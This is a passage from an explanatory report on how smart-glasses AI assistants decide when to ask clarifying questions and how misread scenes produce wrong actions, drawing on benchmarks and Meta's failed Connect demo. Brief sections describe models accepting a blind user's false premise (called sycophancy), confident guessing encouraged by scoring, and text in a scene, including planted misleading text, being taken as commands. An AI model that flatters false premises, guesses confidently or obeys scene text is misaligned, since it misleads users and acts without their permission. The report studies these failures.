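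The score for the first step is the overlap between the model's stretch of footage and the correct one, divided by the total time the two cover. GPT-5 did best, scoring at least 0.1 on 37.3% of the descriptions and at least 0.5 on 12.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 23.3% and 8.7%, and no open model got above 6.3% even at the 0.1 threshold. If the object is visible for 35 seconds, a guess of the same length misses the 0.5 threshold when it is off by 12 seconds, but still meets the 0.1 threshold when it is off by 28. The 0.1 threshold may be good enough for finding a screwdriver, because the assistant could search the surrounding footage for the moment when the user put it down.

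Finding the right moment was the main difficulty. When Kato and colleagues supplied the correct stretch of video, the average overlap between the program's boxes and the correct ones rose from 7.9% to 43.5%. Long videos also made the search harder: Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the looser measure rose from 23.3% to 49.9% with clips of about six minutes, probably because the clips contained fewer similar-looking events. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on the stricter measure from 8.7% to 12.6%.

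The number of frames also mattered. GPT-5's stricter score fell from 12.6% with up to 500 frames per video, about one every five seconds, to 3.6% with 64 frames, about one every 42 seconds. Smart glasses that save battery by taking fewer pictures could make it much harder to find things later. Newer models may do better with the same number of frames.

The descriptions in LongEgoRefer average 63.5 words, and annotators added details until each one fitted only a single moment. This gives the model plenty to search with, so it doesn't need to know anything about the speaker. Real users say far less, as in "the one I used before", because they expect their partner to remember what happened. LongEgoRefer tests long videos without any conversation, and the matching games don't include events, so neither shows how well an assistant would follow the builder's question.

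One possible remedy is to keep a written record instead of searching the raw video and transcript each time. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes three lists for each partner: names the two have agreed on, names still under negotiation, and names they have ruled out. The framework isn't yet a full conversational system, and it covers names but not events. But an assistant could keep similar notes on what the user did with each object, as Gong and colleagues' EgoMemo does for what its camera has recorded. If the notes recorded that the user had driven in the last screws with the large screwdriver and left it on the windowsill, the assistant wouldn't have to search 45 minutes of video. The notes could also include corrections, so nobody would have to ask twice for the same piece to be rotated.

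## When should the assistant ask and when should it act?

An assistant that has worked out what a user probably means still has to decide whether that inference is certain enough to act on. In the milk order, the evidence left a 0.90 probability that the user wanted cow's milk and 0.10 that they wanted oat milk. The assistant could order the cow's milk, or it could ask "the cow's milk?" and wait for an answer. One way to choose is to compare how much inconvenience each option would cause on average.

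### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and q the cost of asking. An assistant that acts at once pays C in a fraction p of such cases and nothing in the rest, so its expected cost is p × C. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it always pays q and never pays C. It should therefore ask when:

p × C > q

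The costs can be in money, time or annoyance, as long as they share a unit. As an invented example, suppose a question costs 1. If the user wants milk added to a shopping list, a wrong entry might cost 5, because the user has to notice and correct it. The expected cost of acting is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, less than 1, so the assistant should add the cow's milk without asking. If the assistant is buying the milk, a mistake might cost 30, because the user ends up with a carton they can't use and no milk for breakfast. The expected cost is then 3, so the assistant should ask.

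Dividing both sides by C gives the highest chance of error that the assistant should accept, q/C. This is 0.20 for the list and about 0.03 for the purchase, so the assistant needs to be 80% sure before adding the milk to a list and about 97% sure before buying it.

A question may still leave a chance of error p′, in which case asking is worthwhile only when (p − p′) × C > q. "Which milk?" might reduce the chance of ordering the wrong kind from 0.10 to 0.01, whereas "what size?" would leave it at 0.10. tianpan.co's *Clarification Budgets* (2026), a blog post for software developers, recommends estimating this reduction before asking. When one interpretation is 95% likely, it suggests acting on that one without asking and offering an easy way to undo it. With the values above, a 0.05 chance of error is low enough for the list (0.25) but not for an irreversible purchase (1.5). The post's more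 useful advice is to set the threshold according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Sometimes covering both possible meanings is better than guessing or asking. If a user at the market stall asks "how much is that?", the assistant can give the prices of both the melon and the squash, which takes only a few more words. Buying both kinds of milk is less attractive. If an unwanted carton counts as a loss of 2, buying both is better than guessing but worse than asking.

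The burden of a question also depends on what the user is doing at that moment. It is low when they are standing idly at the counter, and higher when they are talking to a friend or crossing a road.

### When the assistant's confidence is wrong

The rule needs an accurate value for p. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives a probability of 0.90, it is right about 90% of the time.

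Suppose an overconfident assistant assigns a probability of 0.90 to cow's milk but is right in only 70% of such cases. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for adding the milk to the list and acts, but the true expected loss is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, so it should have asked. For a purchase, overconfidence would do no harm at 0.90, because the assistant would still ask. But if it assigned 0.98 to another order and was right only 90% of the time at that level, it would calculate an expected loss of 0.6 and buy the milk, when the true figure was 3. An underconfident assistant makes the opposite mistake and asks unnecessary questions.

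Like an overconfident assistant, one that ignores the chance of having misread the scene will ask too seldom, especially when its view is poor. In the earlier calculation, a 0.2 chance that the assistant misidentified the emptied carton lowered the probability of cow's milk from 0.90 to 0.74. The expected loss from adding cow's milk to the list then rises to 0.26 × 5 = 1.3, so the assistant should ask even when it is only adding to the list.

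### How the rule relates to the grounding criterion

The ratio q/C roughly quantifies Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion, the point at which understanding is good enough for the purpose. If a wrong answer about a cereal bar would be 1,000 times as bad for the shopper with the nut allergy as being asked a question, the assistant should accept no more than one error in 1,000.

However, p covers only the assistant's side, and the criterion also depends on what the user believes. So even when p is low enough to justify not asking, the reply still has to show the shopper which bar the assistant checked.

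The principle of least collaborative effort also suggests that an occasional question isn't a failure. Saying "Order more of this milk" takes less time and effort than naming the brand, type and size, so a user who speaks this way may still save both overall if the assistant asks about one order in ten.

### Asking for the most important missing detail

The Plug-and-Play Clarifier, the system whose pointing module traces a ray from the user's finger, also has a module for requests that leave out constraints. Yang and colleagues, who presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026, designed it to work with an existing language model and no further training. It repeats four steps:

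1. The model reads the request and the conversation so far, and lists what it knows and what is missing.
2. It gives each missing item a priority, such as "critical" or "important".
3. It asks about the item with the highest priority.
4. It adds the answer to the conversation and starts again.

The loop ends when no high-priority item is missing, and the model then summarizes what the user wants. In the researchers' example, a user looks at a toy and asks, "is this a good gift?" An ordinary assistant assumes the gift is for a young child and recommends the toy. The Clarifier asks about the recipient, occasion, and budget, and learns that the user is shopping for a university student's birthday.

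This procedure has no explicit p, C or q. The priorities partly stand in for C, since a critical detail would presumably spoil the answer if the model got it wrong. But the loop doesn't account for the burden of another question, so it may keep asking after the user would have preferred a guess.

The published results suggest that this happens. On IN3, a set of text requests with known missing details, Yang and colleagues compared the loop with a single long prompt that told the model to do everything at once:

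| Model | Details recovered, single prompt | Details recovered, loop | Rounds, single prompt | Rounds, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.4% | 80.5% | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0% | 74.8% | 1 | 12.07 |

The small Mistral model recovered no missing details with the single prompt, but it did recover some with the loop. Small models are the most likely to run on glasses, but someone in a shop is unlikely to sit through 12 rounds of questions. With the loop, GPT-4 took about twice as many rounds and recovered 5 percentage points more of the missing details. Those extra rounds would be worthwhile only if a mistake were at least 36 times as bad as having to answer a question, assuming that a request lacks one detail, that each extra round is as bad as one question, and that missing the detail always leads to a mistake.

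The test also favours asking more, because GPT-4o judged whether the model's questions covered the missing details, and the user was a program that could not become impatient. Yang and colleagues themselves argue that a phone call would become intolerable if almost every statement needed a pedantic clarification. They are criticising designs that require users to spell everything out, but the argument applies equally to a loop that asks 12 questions.

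### Asking for a better picture

Sometimes the missing information is in the scene, and the user can supply it by moving their head. The Clarifier checks whether the object is in view before it answers. A vision-language model extracts the object's name, such as "menu", from the request, and a detector looks for the object in the image and draws a box around it. If the detector finds nothing, the system tells the user to point the camera at the object.

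If there is a box, the system checks the framing. The box must be neither too small nor too large, and the edge of the image must not cut it off. The system then scores how sharp the image is inside the box:

S = w₁ × L + w₂ × F

L measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. L falls when the camera is out of focus. F is the share of fine detail in the image, and it falls when the camera moves. w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. If S is below a threshold or the framing is poor, the user hears an instruction such as "hold steady" or "move the camera left", and the check repeats with the new image.

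Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 deliberately flawed images from VRA-Ego, a benchmark they recorded with smart glasses. The benchmark's other 500 samples test pointing. The table shows the percentage of images for which each model gave the right correction. The looser score also accepts a partly correct instruction, such as "left" when the answer was "top left".

| Model | Exact, alone | Exact, with checks | Looser, alone | Looser, with checks |
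|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2 | 64.6 | 60.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 61.4 | 57.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.4 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 70.0 |

Simple geometric checks helped every model, because a box that touches the left edge of the image shows which way the camera should turn. Yang and colleagues report that detection and feedback together took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Even with the checks, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an imprecise or wrong instruction for more than a third of the images. Because all the images had flaws, the test couldn't measure how often the system would tell a user to move when the picture was already good enough.

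Moving the camera at the assistant's request takes effort, as answering any question does. Turning towards a menu is easy, but a cook stirring a pan may find it easier to say what is in it than to lean over and bring it into view of the camera in their glasses.

### Asking too seldom and asking too often

A model must detect that a request is unclear before it can decide whether to ask a question. Yang and colleagues tested this ability on CLAMBER, a text benchmark in which the model judges whether a request is vague. With the single prompt, Qwen2.5-7B was right 24.4% of the time, while the much larger Llama-3.1-405B was right 54.9% of the time. The loop raised these scores to 53.0% and 60.1%. Qwen2.5-32B had the best score in the comparison, at 66.0%.

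These scores are low for an essentially yes-or-no judgement. If the test has similar numbers of vague and clear requests, guessing would score about 50%. The small model scored 24.4%, far below that, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Yang and colleagues report that another small model couldn't produce output in the required format. Much of the 29-point gain may therefore come from simpler instructions rather than a better ability to recognise vague requests. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

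In the experiments on common ground, models asked for needless confirmation in the basket game and asked too few questions in the puzzle task. So a developer can't fix both problems by making a model ask more, or less, in every situation.

Asking too often can also make each question less useful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could train users to approve everything. Suppose needless questions about shopping lists have led the user to stop listening closely, and the user now catches only 30% of the errors when the assistant asks "the cow's milk?" For the purchase, the question then saves 0.10 × 0.30 × 30 = 0.9 on average, which is less than the 1 lost by asking.

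### Choosing an error rate in advance

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can decide when to ask without assuming that a model's probabilities are accurate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate, ε, such as 0.10. A standard version of the method then works as follows:

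1. Collect n requests with known right answers. In this example, n is 99.
2. For each request, calculate a score, s = 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is the 90th. Call it ŝ.
4. For a new request, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − ŝ.

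The options that remain form a prediction set. If the new request comes from the same kind of situation as the 99, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks for help. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the idea to teams, in which a robot can ask another robot or a person.

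Suppose ŝ is 0.60 in the milk order. An option then needs a probability of at least 0.40, so only the cow's milk remains and the assistant acts. If the model had often given right answers a very low probability, ŝ might be 0.93. The cut-off would fall to 0.07, both milks would remain, and the assistant would ask. The method therefore compensates for the model's overconfidence by making the assistant ask more often.

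The guarantee limits the average error rate over all requests, so the rate can be higher among those where the assistant acts without asking. If the assistant handles 100 requests and acts without asking on 50 of them, an error rate of 10% allows ten errors. All ten could be among those 50, so the assistant could be wrong in 20% of the cases where it acted alone. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, for example if the designer collected the 99 requests in kitchens and the user is now in a supermarket. And it can't hold if the list of options leaves out the one the user means.

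The designer also has to choose the acceptable error rate, ε, and could use q/C as a guide, setting ε at 0.20 for lists and 0.03 for purchases. Very low rates need a lot of data. To promise no more than one error in 1,000, as the shopper with the allergy might want, the designer would need at least 999 requests with known answers. With fewer, the method would keep every option and always ask.

### Checks that cost less than a question

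An assistant can also act and make its interpretation easy to correct. For example, it could say "adding cow's milk to your list" and continue unless the user objects. If hearing this costs a, the user notices a mistake in time with probability d, and undoing it costs u, the expected cost is:

a + p × [d × u + (1 − d) × C]

Suppose that a is 0.2, d is 0.8 and u is 1, and that the shop holds each order for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it. With the earlier figures, the expected costs are:

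| | Adding to a list | Buying |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Ask first | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Say what it is doing and allow an undo | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The spoken check has the lowest figure in both columns, but only by a small margin for the purchase. If the user noticed fewer than about 76% of mistakes, perhaps because the kitchen was noisy, asking first would be better. The assistant can't take silence as agreement if the user may not have heard the check.

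Naming the object works only if the name distinguishes it from the alternatives. "Ordering milk" would sound right to a user who meant either carton. If two knives look alike, an outline on a display may be clearer than any name, and looking at it takes less time than listening to a description. But most smart glasses have no display, and an outline shows only which object the assistant has chosen. If the assistant outlines the right carton while preparing to check its expiry date, a user who wanted to order more can't tell that the assistant has misunderstood.

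Making an action reversible protects against more kinds of error, including cases where the assistant identifies the right object but misunderstands the user's goal. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends showing the user the list of newsletters first, and offering to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Similarly, a shopping assistant might put the milk in the basket and leave the payment to the user.

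The assistant can't undo some actions, such as sending a message that someone has read or giving a false assurance about a cereal bar that the shopper has eaten. Naming the bar is still worthwhile, but if the assistant couldn't read the whole ingredient list, it should say so and ask to see the rest.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on how their models should handle unclear requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that a request should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to a user who asks for a word that means "happy" would be too literal, because the user may want several to choose from. If a user asks for an essay to flow better, rewriting its argument would be too liberal, since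 the user probably doesn't want the content changed.

The model should look for the most plausible interpretation, including preferences the user wouldn't think to mention, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. In the milk order, it could reasonably assume that the user wants the usual size, but switching to a healthier brand would be too liberal. Askell and colleagues write that "Claude should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." They set no threshold for "genuine", which fits their general preference for judgement over strict rules. They also consider excessive caution a real problem, so asking about everything wouldn't count as the safe choice.

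OpenAI says that when the user's intent is unclear, the model should provide "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. Giving the price of both the melon and the squash would be a robust answer. The model should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions".

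The guidance is stricter when the model can act in the world. If the user's goals are unclear, the model should act carefully and minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. This is close to the rule p × C > q, but it gives most weight to irreversible costs. OpenAI also wants the user and the assistant to agree in advance on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. For example, a user could allow their glasses to reorder groceries up to a certain price, and the assistant would need to ask only about orders above that limit. Without such an agreement or a request, the model shouldn't pursue a goal it has only inferred, so seeing an empty carton wouldn't be enough to justify an order.

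These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the guidance on unclear requests in the document's December 2025 and August 2026 updates, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how far its own models depart from its document. The examples in the guidance mostly involve essays, code, email and travel, where the user can read the assistant's assumptions on a screen. A test for smart glasses could keep the scene and the user's words the same and change only the action, from adding milk to a list to buying it. An assistant that follows the rule should add the milk without asking, but ask before buying it.

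## How does a misread scene lead to a wrong action?

Weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake protects the user only if the assistant is unsure. Suppose the user holds up a carton of oat milk and says "order more of this", and the assistant is 99% sure the carton holds cow's milk. A purchase required only about 97% certainty, so the assistant correctly follows the rule and buys cow's milk without asking.

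A misreading is an assistant's false belief about the scene, or about what the user perceives or means in it. The assistant forms an account of the scene from the camera's images, infers from it what the user wants, and then acts. Unless a later step rechecks the images, only the user can notice a misreading. The table gives five ways a misreading can start, with invented examples.

| Cause | Misreading | Wrong action |
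|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The assistant takes decaffeinated coffee for ordinary coffee | It orders ordinary coffee |
| Wrong state of the activity | It takes a bowl of unmixed ingredients for finished batter | It tells the cook to start baking |
| A view the user doesn't share | It assumes that the user has noticed a step down | It says "go straight on" |
| Outdated context | It relies on an image of a departure board from ten minutes ago | It sends the user to the old platform |
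| Words that weren't a request | It hears a friend say "book it" to someone else | It books a table |

### The wrong object

*Ego2Web* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tests both how agents interpret a scene and how they act on it. It pairs egocentric videos with 500 tasks for agents that use websites. In one task, the agent has to identify the second boxed snack bar that a shopper picks up, open the Amazon page for that exact flavour, and report the calories and sugar in each bar. If the agent identifies the wrong bar, it will report on the wrong product even if it does every other step correctly.

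The agents, including one that used GPT-5.4, fell about 40% short of perfect performance when people judged the results. Some of those failures happened on the websites and were unrelated to the video. Yu and colleagues also found that earlier automatic judges couldn't assess these tasks properly because they used only the agent's actions and screenshots, which can look just as successful when the agent buys the wrong bar. The researchers therefore gave their own judge the relevant part of the video as well, and its verdicts matched people's about 84% of the time.

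Other tests suggest that misidentification is a common error. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers to visual reasoning tasks from 24 models. In 20% of them, the model had misidentified an object, a person or someone's role, and in another 21% it had missed a decisive visual cue. When at least five models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason, so asking a second model to check the first may not help much. General-purpose models get about three in ten pointing questions wrong, even when the user is deliberately showing them the object.

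### The wrong state of the activity

The best-known example of an assistant misjudging a user's progress is Meta's demonstration of live AI at its Connect conference on September 17, 2025. The chef Jack Mancuso wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in a kitchen on the company's campus. According to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025), he started the session by saying "Hey Meta, start Live AI", and the assistant complimented the setup and mentioned soy sauce and other ingredients. When Mancuso asked what to do first to make a Korean-inspired steak sauce, the assistant kept repeating, "You've already combined the base ingredients."

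Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo…*, reports that the assistant then suggested steps for a sauce that Mancuso hadn't started. Mancuso blamed the Wi-Fi and handed back to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who joked about the Wi-Fi too.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation on Instagram. The venue's speakers had broadcast Mancuso's wake phrase, which started live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. According to Bosworth, quoted in TechRadar, Meta had also routed live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, but had done so for everyone on the building's access points. All those glasses then overloaded the server. The rehearsal had gone smoothly because far fewer glasses were in the building. Futurism reports that Bosworth called the incident a "demo fail,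 not a product fail".

An overloaded server could explain slow, broken or missing replies, but not why the replies that arrived contained a specific false statement. UploadVR points out that Bosworth didn't address this. It suggests that the failing server may have sent stored replies from the rehearsal, or that Meta may have partly faked the demonstration. It is also possible that the server lost some of the images and the model guessed what was missing. Nobody outside Meta can tell which explanation is right. If the replies were stored, the model didn't misread the kitchen, because it had produced those replies for the rehearsal scene.

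Mancuso would have had the same problem in each case. The assistant spoke as if it were following the cooking, and gave no sign that anything was wrong with its view. A safer design would check that it has received recent images before making any statement about the user's progress, and would say so if it hadn't. (Meta's other failed demonstration that evening, a video call that Zuckerberg couldn't answer, came from a bug in the display software.)

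One failure under unusual conditions shows little about how often live AI makes such mistakes. UploadVR's reporter had tried the feature and found that it worked as Meta described. The tests of step-by-step guidance are better evidence. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved on too early in almost half of the steps.

Misjudging a task's progress can also lead an assistant to give unsafe advice, even when it knows the relevant safety rule. *LifeEval* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday assistance, treats tracking a task and judging whether an action is safe as separate abilities. An assistant may know that people shouldn't eat raw chicken but still tell the user to serve it because it mistakes the raw chicken in the pan for cooked.

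### A view the user does not share

Mancuso could look at the ingredients and see that the assistant was wrong. A blind user can't, and may have no other way to tell. The difference between what a user and an assistant can perceive is therefore clearest when the user is blind. Blind users also can't easily tell what their camera is pointing at, so their images tend to be worse.

*EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on video that blind and visually impaired people recorded in daily life. The dataset has 5,311 questions about more than 1,300 clips, which average 40 seconds. Only about one question in six came directly from blind people. GPT-4o wrote most of the rest, which people checked and often edited, and 111 blind volunteers rated a sample for relevance. The models could use only the video up to the moment of the question. The table shows the percentage of correct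 answers. The human scores come from three university students who watched the same videos.

| Type of question | People | GPT-4o | Best model for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 70.4 | 66.4 | 72.5 |
| Reading information | 87.0 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Navigation | 83.1 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Safety warnings | 91.9 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| Social communication | 94.7 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Finding other help | 96.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
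| Overall | 87.4 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The models did about as well as people on questions about tools, where general knowledge helps, but much worse on navigation and safety, where a wrong answer could cause an injury. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Some wrong answers were misidentifications. When a user asked "what is this?" about a billboard, GPT-4o answered that it was a mobile phone. In other cases, the models described the scene correctly but didn't account for what the user couldn't see. When one user asked where the bus stop was, every model said it was on the right side of the road. The useful answer was that it was five to ten metres straight ahead. Another user asked "is there a road ahead?", and every model said yes, although obstacles blocked the way and the user needed to move right first.

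One user asked how to get to the nearest bridge while standing on it. No model pointed this out. Some answered that they didn't know, and others gave directions, such as walking straight or taking a boat. Xiao and colleagues call this sycophancy because the models accepted the false assumption in the question. A Bayesian listener could make the same mistake if it assumed that the speaker could see the scene. A sighted person who asks for the nearest bridge is almost certainly not on one, but the same question from a blind person is much weaker evidence of where they are.

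Telling the models that the user was blind helped only slightly, raising GPT-4o's score from 58.1% to 59.3%. Training on other EgoBlind questions helped more. It raised the score of one small model, InternVL2.5-8B, from 53.5% to 58.1% and its safety score from 58.0% to 67.2%, but its score on tools fell from 61.1% to 47.6%.

An assistant for blind people also needs to detect when its view is poor. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 hours of video, most of it by visually impaired people, in which something often covers the camera, the exposure is wrong, or the picture is upside down. It tests whether models detect such problems and tell the user to adjust the camera. A sighted user would usually notice a thumb over the lens, but a blind user may take the assistant's silence to mean that the path is clear.

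Sighted users share this problem to a lesser degree, since nobody notices everything in front of them. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, mistakes about lines of sight caused 23% of the failures on tasks that involved an unfamiliar viewpoint. An assistant that misjudges what its user can see may leave out the warning the user most needs.

### Outdated context

An observation can go out of date before the assistant uses it. In one EgoBlind video, a user passes an escalator and then asks how to get to it. The escalator is now behind them and to the right, so the model has to combine its earlier position with how the user has turned since, and none of the models managed to do this.

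In another video, a shopper asks which section of the store they are in "right now". The shopper was in the rice section, but 10 of the 12 models whose answers Xiao and colleagues print said it was the produce section. The researchers attribute such errors to models relying on the wrong frames, even though the prompt specified that the question came at the end of the video.

Using only the latest image would not solve the problem. When GPT-4o received only the image from the moment of the question, its score for reading information rose from 61.2% to 63.0%, but its score for safety warnings fell from 58.8% to 52.5%. A single picture of a road doesn't show which way a car is moving. An assistant therefore needs to keep earlier images and determine which still apply, since a shop's name will probably be the same in ten minutes but a traffic light may change within ten seconds.

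People make this kind of mistake too. *FlowBench* (2026) tested how well people and models judge the effect of a movement on a scene. People answered 84% of the questions correctly when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer. On questions about which things were nearer, they got 54% right of those where the answer changed, and every wrong answer they gave had been correct before the movement. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better than people on questions about distance, though people and models answered different sets of questions. The newest models may therefore be less prone to this error than the EgoBlind results suggest, at least when they have clear images and are asked directly about a change.

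### Words that were not a request

Smart glasses pick up many words that their user never addressed to the assistant. During the broadcast at Connect, for example, each pair of glasses in the building responded to Mancuso's words as if its own wearer had said them. Starting a session did the other wearers little harm, but a broadcast request to send a message or buy something could have done much more. UploadVR notes that Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri can restrict sensitive commands to a voice they recognise, but that Meta AI had no such feature at the time.

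An assistant that recognises the user's voice can still act wrongly, because users also talk to other people. If someone says "get some milk on your way home" into a phone, their glasses might mistake this for a request to order milk. The assistant has to work out whom the user is talking to as well as who is talking, but the words may fit either listener equally well.

Written words in a scene cause a similar problem. A poster may read "book now", and a leaflet may include an instruction to call a number. A vision-language model takes in these words along with the user's speech, and it could confuse the two unless its developer has trained it to keep them apart. Some people may also put misleading text where an assistant will read it. EgoBlind includes a related test, in which the researchers extracted the text visible in the scene and added it to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from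 59.4% to 56.7% on half of the test questions, while three other models changed by less than half a point. The extra words didn't help and may have distracted GPT-4o, but the test doesn't show that any model obeyed them.

A sensible rule is for the assistant to treat words in the scene as information and take permission to act only from the user. If the user asks what a poster is advertising, the assistant can answer from the poster's text. If the user says "follow this recipe", the assistant can use the recipe card to guide the cooking, but a line on the card recommending a brand of butter doesn't authorise the assistant to buy it.

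### When glasses can buy and send

Misreadings matter more once an assistant can use its user's accounts. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that connects Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to two AI systems. Gemini Live handles sight and speech, receiving about one compressed image per second. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can browse the web, write emails and manage a calendar. When the user asks for an action, Gemini sends OpenClaw a written instruction, such as "add eggs to my shopping list".

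OpenClaw receives a short text instruction from Gemini instead of the scene itself. If Gemini has misread a carton, OpenClaw gets a clear and sensible order for the wrong product, with nothing in the text to indicate the mistake.

In a laboratory study, 12 people used VisionClaw and two simpler arrangements for four tasks: making a note from a receipt, drafting an email to the author of a printed paper, looking up a book on Amazon and adding it to the cart if its rating was high enough, and controlling a light bulb. The table shows how often they succeeded.

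| Arrangement | Who carried out the task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses with Gemini Live | The participant, by hand | 97.9% |
| Phone with OpenClaw | The agent, from what the participant told it | 89.6% |
| VisionClaw | The agent, using the glasses' camera | 85.4% |

These differences were not statistically significant, and the study was small. But their order is consistent with people catching misreadings when they do the last step themselves. VisionClaw's 85.4% success rate means it failed seven of 48 attempts. Five of those failures were on the receipts task, where its success rate was only 58%. Liu and colleagues attribute these mainly to the small print, which the system often misread. But participants completed tasks 13% to 37% faster with VisionClaw than with the other arrangements, and found them easier.

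One participant said "you will always have to double check". Checking a receipt takes only a few seconds, but it uses up some of the time the assistant saved, and a blind user can't do it by eye.

Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their daily lives for an average of about 14 days. Of their 555 requests, 39% used the camera, 19% involved shopping and 14% involved messages or email. They willingly delegated minor tasks but didn't trust the system with purchases or emails to important contacts, so they checked those on a screen. Their caution is informative because they knew the system better than an ordinary user would.

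Users also had trouble telling whether a task was still running or had silently failed. A user who hears nothing may repeat an order, and the agent did once point out a duplicate in a shopping cart. The median response took 12.2 seconds, long enough to walk about 17 metres at a normal pace, so a user who says "this shop" may be in front of a different one by the time the agent responds.

In one case, a researcher asked VisionClaw to do something with a printed paper, without realising that it had moved out of view. The system used an earlier image and did what the researcher wanted. This worked because the paper hadn't changed. If the researcher had picked up a different paper in the meantime, relying on the earlier image could have made the system act on the wrong one. Almost three in ten requests in this part of the study set off four or more operations, so a single mistake could affect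 a search, a note and an email before anyone noticed.

### Where the remaining errors come from

Better models will misread scenes less often, but vision is still a weak point in the best ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

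The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries, so the 73% may not match the share of errors in everyday use. They also used still images, without the blur and poor framing of video from a camera on a moving head.

Kelly and colleagues also asked whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they don't use it reliably. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The top five models could solve every family when they had several tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all the variants and tries. So on these questions, the best models usually have the ability but sometimes fail to use it.

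Random misreadings are relatively easy to guard against. If a model misread a label 4% of the time, two independent readings would both be wrong only 0.16% of the time. The assistant could read the label twice before a purchase and, if the readings differed, ask the user.

However, models repeat some errors consistently. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each tried 2,876 visual questions three times, and all eight failed 461 of the questions (16%) on every attempt. This happened with 62% of the counting questions and 37% of those on recognising text. GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison later and may have answered some of these questions correctly, but the best score on recognising text was still only 45.3%. Checking again, or with another model, is unlikely to reveal errors like these. An assistant could read the same ingredient list three times, miss the hazelnuts each time,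 and become more confident that the bar was safe.

### Is a misreading a kind of misalignment?

Misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues something other than what its users or developers want. By that definition, an assistant that buys cow's milk because it misread a carton isn't misaligned. It was trying to order the milk in the user's hand, and better vision would fix the error without any change to its aims. Calling every mistake misalignment would make it harder to identify systems whose aims are wrong, which need different remedies.

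Some of these errors are arguably also misalignment, because training influences how a model behaves when it can't see well. In one EgoBlind video, a blind user asks which lift button they have just pressed. The right answer was the third floor. GPT-4o answered the first floor, while three other models said they didn't know, and the benchmark marked all four answers wrong. (It accepts "I don't know" only when the annotators also gave that answer, as they did for about one question in ten.) But GPT-4o's answer is worse for the user, who may get out on the wrong floor.

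The effect of such scoring is easy to work out. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability r of being right earns r on average, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess earns r − k(1 − r), and the model should answer only when:

r > k ÷ (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right answer earns one, and declining to answer scores zero, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A developer who trained a model with no penalty for wrong answers would be rewarding confident guesses, which would not serve a blind person trying to use a lift. The model's poor view of the button would be a failure of perception, but naming a floor anyway would be a mild failure of alignment.

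The two failures can produce the same action. In this invented example, two assistants each buy a carton of milk that has a 30% chance of being the wrong one. As before, the penalty is 30 for a mistake and 1 for a question.

| | Chance of error it assigns | Expected loss by its own estimate | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
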